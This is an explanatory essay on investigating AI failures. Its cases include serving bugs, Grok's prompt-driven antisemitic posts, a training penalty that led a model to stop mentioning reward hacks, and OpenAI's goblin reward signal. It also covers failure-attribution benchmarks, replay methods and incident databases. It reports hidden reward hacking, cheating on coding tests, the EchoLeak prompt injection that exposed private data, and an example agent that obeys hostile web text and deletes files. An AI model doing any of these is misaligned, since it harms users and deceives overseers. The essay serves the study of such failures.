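One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine adjustment to how the servers shared the work, and two days later, in the worst hour, the bug affected 16 percent. The adjustment would have done no damage without the bug, so roughly 15 of those 16 percentage points required both the bug and the adjustment.

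Another bug corrupted some answers, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Engineers found the misconfiguration that caused it and removed it on 2 September.

The remaining bug affected how Claude picks its next word. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug it had been masking. Rolling back the August change stopped the failure, even though that change had fixed a real fault and the bug that caused the bad answers was older.

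This bug was also hard to observe. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows whether it had affected that model.

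xAI used ablation on the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after Grok posted antisemitic messages that praised Hitler. In the company's apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI wrote that a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 had brought back a set of old instructions. The change was live for 16 hours.

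Willison (2025) reproduces a further statement in which xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. One was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply just like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether each line caused problems alone or only in combination with the others.

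xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. That is true of the code change, which did not alter the model. It need not be true of the effect, because another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Testing this would mean giving the instructions to a different model, and xAI reported no such test.

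Elon Musk, who owns xAI, emphasised the model. In a post of 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote about the general difficulty of steering Grok between political extremes. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Because the post was about this general difficulty, it does not contradict the company's account. If both are right, the instructions and the model interacted, and improving either might have prevented the messages.

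### Causes in training

Engineers can remove a line from a prompt in minutes. To test a suspected cause in a model's training the same way, they have to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore look for cheaper comparisons.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Such a penalty could teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

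To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Between the start and end of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

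Comparing the start of training with the end cannot show that the penalty was responsible, because training changes a model in many other ways. Google therefore also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first. But the two runs were not identical. The quoted comparison also covers only mentions of hacking, so the evidence that the penalty taught the model to mention hacking less is stronger than the evidence that it made the model hack more.

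Researchers can also stop training early, which works like a rollback. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only two stages of training. These were pretraining on large amounts of data and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The early and finished versions behaved very similarly in tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and several other traits.

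The researchers concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together caused most of the traits they tested, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and it could miss later changes that cancelled each other out. The researchers did not extend the conclusion to other companies' models.

Finding the training stage that caused a failure does not identify which data caused it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing the fine-tuning examples that show the unwanted trait and training again often works surprisingly poorly, and it discusses seven possible reasons. Redundancy in the data would produce this result if the remaining examples were enough to teach the trait.

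OpenAI's trouble with goblins illustrates the cost of retraining. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. The company traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the signal scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. Later training also spread the habit to other personalities, so some of the remaining third came from the same reward signal, and the two-thirds figure doesn't measure that signal's full share of the problem.

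OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often. In its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about goblins. Such an instruction can hide a habit without removing its cause, and it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without the faulty reward signal.

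Researchers are also trying to measure causes while training is under way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Apollo developed it because arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative.

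### How many runs a test needs

Small effects take many runs to detect, even when engineers can change a system freely. Suppose a coding model solves 70 percent of tasks, and an engineer wants to know whether a new prompt has lowered this to 67 percent. The number of independent runs needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 3-point fall. The next bracket measures how much individual runs vary. The last term is the square of the fall, so a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect. If "3 percent" means 3 percent of the original 70, the rate falls only to 67.9, and each version needs about 7,600 runs.

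The runs also have to be independent. Running 100 tasks 38 times each gives 3,800 results, but they mostly show how the model performs on those 100 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. In the two-fault example, removing the model's flaw from the failing system lowers the harm rate from 12 to 3 percent, a difference that takes about 130 runs per version to detect. Adding the same flaw to the sound system raises the rate from 1 to 2 percent, which takes about 2,300 runs per version. When faults make each other worse, testing changes one at a time before release is therefore less informative than ablation after a failure and takes more runs.

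Interactions are harder to measure than the effects of single changes. Estimating one means comparing two differences, so the random errors of four measured rates affect the result. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a balanced test, the estimate has twice the standard error of an estimate of one change's average effect. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Detecting a 3-point fall takes about 7,500 runs over two versions, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 30,000 over four. The 16 in the title applies when the interaction is half as large as the average effect, so detecting a 1.5-point interaction here would take about 120,000 runs.

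Factorial tests can nevertheless save runs. To test three changes one at a time against a common baseline, an engineer needs four versions and about 15,000 runs. A factorial test has eight versions, but half of them include any given change, so every run helps to estimate all three effects. It therefore needs only about 940 runs per version, or 7,500 in all. However, it estimates each change's average effect over all the settings of the other changes. In the two-fault example, the model's flaw has an average effect of 5 points, although its effect is not 5 points in any version of the system.

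Testing every combination of twenty changes would require 1,048,576 versions of the system. Testing only the baseline, each single change and each pair would require 211. Engineers can instead test half of the changes at a time, keep whichever half produces the failure and divide it again. If one change out of twenty caused the failure, this method finds it in about five rounds. The method doesn't work if the failure requires two changes that end up in different halves, because neither half produces the failure by itself.

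Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If an engineer tests twenty changes at the 5 percent significance level and none of them does anything, on average one will still appear to have an effect. Testing that change again with new runs is a good way to check whether the effect is real.

### Users and company investigators

Engineers can't reset a model's users the way they can reset the model. Suppose someone tells the sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a plan to quit a job, gets an enthusiastic answer and writes back even more determined. Engineers can give the first message to the version before it and get a calmer reply. But the person's recorded second message responds to the enthusiastic answer, and nobody knows what they would have written after the calmer one. The same difficulty affects replays of a single agent's run if people took part in it.

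A company can avoid this by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the groups. The comparison measures the average effect on people, not what would have happened to a particular person. Assigning versions at random is also hard to justify once the company suspects that one is harmful, though staggered releases sometimes serve as natural experiments.

In 2025 Anthropic restricted its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users' privacy but kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

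Only the company can run most of these tests, because only it has the old versions, training data and logs. It therefore decides which changes to test and which results to publish. Some of what companies have published embarrasses them, which makes it more believable. OpenAI wrote that launching the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts was "the wrong call", and Anthropic called lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort "the wrong tradeoff".

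Outsiders can still check the symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit the changes Anthropic identified but cannot rule out others.

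One user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counter five of the model's bad habits, and the model's output improved. InfoQ took this as confirmation that the length limit had lowered quality. But the script countered all five habits at once, so the improvement does not show which of them mattered, or that the length limit caused any of them.

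Another commenter suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut its own costs, and that faster responses were an excuse. Re-running the system could not settle that, because it concerns the company's motives rather than what the software did. Outsiders also could not have re-run the full system, because they could reinstall the March version of Claude Code but not restore the settings on Anthropic's servers that month. Outside investigators therefore mostly have to work from whatever records of a failure survive.

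## Tracing one AI agent's failure through its records

Re-running different versions of an AI system shows which changes raise its failure rate. But when an AI agent deletes someone's files, that person wants to know what caused that particular deletion. They can't learn this from the failure rate, because a new prompt might double deletions across all users and still have played no part in theirs.

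An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. The mistake that causes a failure may come dozens of steps before any visible damage, so investigators begin with the record of the run.

### What an agent's record holds

A full record contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the web pages, emails and files the agent read. It also contains the reasoning the model wrote before acting, and every tool call (a request to another program, such as a browser or a database) with the program's reply. A good record also lists which accounts and files the agent had permission to access and what it could do with them.

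*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups and matches each group to the evidence investigators need.

| Group | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, which stay the same in every use | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | System documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
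| Contextual factors, which belong to one use | An unclear request, excessive permissions, a faulty tool, hostile text | User prompts, material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors, which are mistakes in the agent's behaviour | Overlooking, misunderstanding, choosing badly, acting incorrectly | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

Scaffolding is the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its actions to tools. System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which comes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" without assuming that agents think as people do.

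Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal the recipient's private data. The scaffolding's failure to filter out the instructions was a system factor, and the attacker's email in the inbox was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public does not have the logs and reasoning text needed to tell which explanation is right.

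Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and context can overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise investigators to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy, or both. That is sensible for repairs, but it means two investigators who agree on every fact of a failure could still classify it differently.

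Reasoning text is the easiest evidence to trust too much, because it looks like an explanation. It does not always match the process that produced the action, so a statement in it is a hypothesis to test. It can still be informative, as when OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. Records may also be missing. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

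### Naming the agent and the decisive step

Reading a long record is slow, especially when several agents worked together. In automated failure attribution, researchers give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. People designed the other, Magentic-One, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

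Their definition of a decisive error is a but-for test for a single step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone replaces agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

When several errors meet this condition, the benchmark selects the earliest. This is a convention, because when two mistakes were both necessary for a failure, nothing in the run makes the earlier one more of a cause.

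The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions change as needed "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent makes two unrelated mistakes, at steps 3 and 7, and each is enough to ruin the task. If everything goes well after step 3 is corrected, step 3 is decisive. If the agent still makes its mistake at step 7, the task fails anyway, and neither step is decisive on its own.

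Three experts produced the labels by reading the records, which took them about 84 hours in total, and judging what a correction would have done. They did not correct the steps and run the systems again. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model as the judge, mostly with GPT-4o: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the record it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole record at once named the right agent most often, in 53.5 percent of cases, while reading step by step found the exact step most often, in 14.2 percent. On short runs, reading the whole record at once found the step less often than random guessing would have.

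Accuracy rose considerably in 2026. *FALAT*, from June, found the step in 46.0 percent of short runs and 29.1 percent of long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got better results just by prompting newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4 percent of short runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 percent of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the second figure would be 11 runs out of 28.

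The best result on the full benchmark is in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method named the right agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the right step in 52.7 percent. The method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. The method picked step 16, as the experts had.

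| Study | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average of short and long runs | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* (2026) | Who&When, short / long runs | 46.0% / 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short / long runs | 52.4% / 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 runs with planted errors | 80.3% |
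| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs with planted errors | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | CatchBench, 126 natural failures | 37.5% |

### Planted errors and disputed labels

The highest scores in the table come from Who&When Pro, whose makers planted an error at one step of a run and let the system continue. The error's location is therefore known without expert judgment. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their method separately on each benchmark. Its accuracy was 90.9 percent on the planted errors but only 27.1 percent on the natural failures in TraceElephant.

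Planting an error can leave clues that natural failures lack. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro. In 310 of them, the agent's reasoning text stopped right after the planted error. A simple classifier given one step's reasoning at a time, without the rest of the run, found the error in all 311. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 58.8 percent.

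Xu and Gao then trained four models on these labels. All four scored at least 99.7 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The models had learned to spot where the reasoning stopped. Clues like this may explain part of the drop that Duan and colleagues found, but their natural benchmarks also had far fewer runs to learn from. TraceElephant's runs are also longer, averaging about 27 steps against 6.

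Natural failures have the opposite weakness, because experts disagree about which steps caused them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2 percent were marked by all three and 56.1 percent by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will call an early attempt to write code a mistake, while one who accepts either approach will look for a later error.

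In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single right answer have made models look worse at this task than they are. Their figures probably overstate disagreement about the decisive step, since experts who mark different lists of mistakes may still agree on the most important one. But the example about strategy is a real difficulty, because running the agents again could show whether a web search would have worked, but not whether they were wrong to try code first.

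### Correcting a step and replaying the run

A more direct way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and replay the run from there. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this idea. Small models worked as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen other models each read the record of a failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from the replacement action without further help.

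Canale and Soulis scored each proposal by

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

They ran five replays for each rate. The second rate is a placebo, needed because an agent may succeed on another try without any correction. When they picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 percent of the replays succeeded. For a system that solved mathematics problems, *MASIF* (2026) reports that 42.1 percent of failed runs succeeded when replayed with nothing changed. Correcting the suspected step brought a clear further benefit in four of the seven setups the researchers tested, but not in this one.

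On 62 failures that rarely resolved on their own, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. But none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Choosing the step that most other models chose was a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often, on 87 percent of the failures, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

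One failure shows how several steps can pass the test. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Its 44-step run failed because the final email was missing or incomplete.

| Step | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A better email to the customer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
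| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The better email and the first of the order lookups each seem to repair the run, so it may have no single decisive step. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether an intervention works, which need not identify the earliest cause. Five replays are also very few. If the replacement had no effect and three of ten replays succeeded, all three would be in the replacement group about one time in twelve by chance.

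When steps interact, researchers can use the Shapley value to divide the effect among them. Jaineet Shah's 2026 method, Causal Agent Replay, does this by changing steps and re-running what follows, but Shah has tested it only on two artificial models of a run. As in the earlier example with two missing checks, the shares depend on how researchers list the causes, here as steps or as agents.

All these methods assume that a replay starts from the same conditions as the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this assumption with 24 saved states of an environment in which tools fail at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

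The five restored copies of each state always matched each other, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The snapshots had saved the data but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every replay matched the original run. The actions in this test came from a fixed script, and the final outcome never changed, so the test does not show how often such differences would mislead someone investigating a real agent.

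Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should change that thing, replay the run and report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original. They also warn against correcting only the record. If an agent's mistake damaged a database, deleting the mistake from the text the agent sees leaves the database damaged. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, where the same input can give different outputs. Investigators then have to compare failure rates over many replays.

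### What 200 replays can establish

Suppose a user asks an agent to find installation instructions for a software project. One web page contains hostile text telling AI agents to delete the project's files, and the agent obeys. Investigators restore the files and the record to their state when the page loaded, then run the agent 200 times under each of three conditions. The agent deletes the files in 80 percent of runs with the hostile text, 2 percent without it, and 25 percent when the investigators keep the text but use another model.

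These differences are far too large to be due to chance. From that point in the run, the text raises the probability of deletion by 78 percentage points, and using the original model instead of the other one raises it by 55. Permissions also mattered, because an agent that could read the files but not delete them would have done no harm.

The replays also provide strong evidence about the text's role on the original occasion. On 100 occasions like it, the agent would delete the files 80 times with the text and twice without it. Even if both of those two occasions are among the 80, the text made the difference on the other 78. The probability that the files would have survived without the text is therefore at least 78/80, or 97.5 percent, if the original occasion was typical of the replays.

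The same reasoning gives a much less precise answer for the other model, which would have deleted the files on 25 of the 100 occasions. If all 25 are among the 80 on which the original model deleted the files, the other model would have spared them on 55 of those 80, or 69 percent. But up to 20 of the 25 could be occasions on which the original model spared the files, in which case the other model would have spared them on 75 of the 80, or 94 percent.

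More replays would measure the 80 and the 25 more precisely, but would not show how far they overlap, because each replay uses only one model. Investigators could give both models the same random numbers, but two models can turn the same numbers into different choices, and the result would depend partly on how investigators matched numbers to choices. Investigators can say that the other model is much less likely to obey this text, but they cannot say what it would have done that day.

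The conclusion is also limited because all the replays begin when the page loads. Another model might have searched differently and never opened the page. Testing that would require replaying the whole task with a copy of the web as it was at the time.

The results also don't show how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the text. If the other model also deletes files 2 percent of the time without the text, then 55 of the 78 percentage points that the text adds appear only with the original model, and the replays cannot divide those 55 points between the model and the text.

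### How access limits the investigation

The investigators in this example had the page, the prompts, the permissions and a working copy of the agent, but many investigators have less. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's internal parameters and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployment, such as logs, prompts, stored documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour that outsiders can observe.

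They illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, hostile instructions, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can show | Confidence |
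|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | The behaviour is linked to poisoned training examples | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way | Low |

The regulator cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read. The confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgments about an imaginary case, and nobody has measured how often each kind of investigator is right. They warn that even white-box methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models. Access is also often incomplete, so an investigator may have a model's parameters but not its training data, or logs but not the standing instructions.

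Evidence disappears at different speeds. The model's working memory may last only for a single request, and the exact text it received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Stored documents last longer, but their contents change. The trained model and its training data last longest and are often the most useful for finding the origin of a fault. However, they usually stay with the provider, while the harm is often discovered elsewhere.

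A provider may also update or withdraw the model before an outsider can test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable record that links an output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Without one, a regulator investigating the deleted files could show the hostile page to the current version of the agent and count the deletions. If the agent deleted files in 10 percent of the tests, the regulator could not tell whether the attack had always been weak or the company had since made the agent more resistant.

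## Comparing many AI incidents

Bernanke avoided relying on a single case by comparing many countries. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, far more than the 26 countries in his regressions. But he had the same measure of output for every country, knew when each left the gold standard, and included countries with and without panics. AI incident records rarely contain such consistent measurements or comparable cases in which no incident occurred.

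### What a comparison needs

To find out whether an automatic check on a model's output prevents harm, investigators need similar systems, some with the check and some without, and records that use the same definition of harm for all of them. They also need to know how often people used each kind of system without harm.

Incident reports alone can't show whether the missing check contributed to harm, because they leave out harmless uses. If 80 of 100 incidents involved systems without the check, its absence could look like the main cause even if it made no difference. That would be the case if 80 percent of all uses also took place on systems without it. If only 20 percent did, those systems caused harm 16 times as often per use. Investigators could estimate this percentage from a random sample of ordinary sessions, without counting every harmless use.

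*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) distinguishes analysing one incident from analysing many. To analyse a single incident, investigators reconstruct what happened and identify the technical, organisational and contextual factors behind it, for example by replaying an agent's run. Analysing many incidents means looking for patterns and recurring contributors, which requires shared categories and a common reporting system.

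Organisations disagree about whether a near miss counts as an AI incident, when one incident ends and another begins, and what a report should contain. Some other high-risk industries routinely record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Researchers have used the existing incident databases to find recurring kinds of harm and to study how organisations respond. These studies can show which harms are commonly reported, but they can't show what would have prevented them.

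### The two main databases

The non-profit AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms involving AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports reach each of them.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
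| Source | Mostly news articles, which anyone can submit | Groups of news articles from a news-monitoring service |
| Who selects the entries | Human editors | Language models |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Size in mid-November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 19,050 incidents and hazards |

The incident numbers are identifiers, so 1828 is not an exact total. Anyone can submit, but 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of submissions by the spring.

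Entries in either database can represent very different amounts of harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. In the OECD monitor, one event can produce several entries, because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window and later coverage can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

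The outcomes are also too varied to add together. The OECD monitor's entries for 10 November 2026 include a forged takeover bid, 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The monitor also lists Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into consistent categories. The sorting makes similar incidents easier to find, but it cannot add facts missing from the original news articles, such as whether a system had an output check.

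### Counts and rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose product A has 30 recorded incidents in 3 million uses and product B has 10 in half a million. A has three times as many incidents, but its rate is 10 per million uses and B's rate is 20 per million. Even this comparison is uncertain. If the two products were equally risky, chance alone would give B at least 10 of the 40 incidents about one time in 20. And if journalists were twice as likely to report a failure of B as a failure of A, the true rates would be equal.

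Press reports often give counts without rates. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The use of AI also grew quickly in that period, so the rise does not show that AI became less safe per use. The OECD says that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, but this does not show that AI has become safer per use, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

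To estimate a rate for the chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues combined estimates of the number of American users with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that chatbots had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses therefore rose, but their share of these conversations fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

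The contrast illustrates well why rates matter, but the evidence that the rate fell is weak. Mengesha and colleagues inferred the fall from OpenAI's figures on how its own models respond to challenging conversations, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. After allowing for rough estimates of the errors, they found only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

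### Selective reporting

For an incident to enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record of it and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues compare these six steps to a series of filters. If half of the remaining incidents passed each filter, 1 in 64 would reach the database.

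The filters also distort the mix of causes. A shocking chatbot answer in English can become news and is easy to trace to AI. A credit-scoring model that unfairly rejects people in certain postcodes may never attract attention. Databases therefore probably contain too many failures in which the model's part is obvious, and too few in which it is hidden behind an organisation's ordinary decisions. Counting how often each cause appears in a database would repeat this bias.

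Companies could report more of what they know, but a written record of harm may help someone sue them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that a network of shared incident data would develop. It has not, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) gives this legal risk as a main reason.

Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to research. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports about faked election videos had led him to search the country's older news. He warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurred there.

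Data on self-driving cars can be used to test how closely incident records based on news reports follow a fuller count. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records from January 2019 to February 2025 with the AI Incident Database. The state received up to 22 collision reports in a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

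The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in reporting did not strengthen the correlation much. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance.

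These results show that the database is a poor guide to the monthly number of collisions. It may still capture serious crashes, because the collisions it misses could be minor ones, which California's rule covers but the press has little reason to report.

### Shared models and changing systems

Many AI products run on the same few models. If 25 products use the same flawed model, all 25 may fail together. Counting these failures as 25 independent cases would exaggerate the evidence, much as counting each month of the American Depression as a separate case did. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to count harm from one model across many deployments.

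Statisticians have a standard correction for cases that come in groups of equal size:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of products, m is the number that share each model, and ρ is the correlation between the harm rates of two products with the same model. With 100 products, 25 per model and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/13, or about 8. Adding another 100 products built on the same four models would barely raise that number.

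AI products that share a model are not independent cases, but neither were the countries Bernanke compared, since the gold standard linked them. Although such products are a poor sample for studying flaws in models, investigators can use them to study deployment because the model does not vary. For example, they could compare products that have an output check with those that do not.

AI systems also change quickly. The estimate that chatbots responded badly in 33 percent of the self-harm conversations in 2025 is an average over several versions of ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a rate of 60 percent until July, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, so the average does not match the rate in any of these periods.

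News-based records are usually too slow to track such changes. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, the average reporting delay was 170 days. The three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 lasted between four days and about five weeks. If software reports took as long to arrive, each change would have ended months before most of the evidence appeared.

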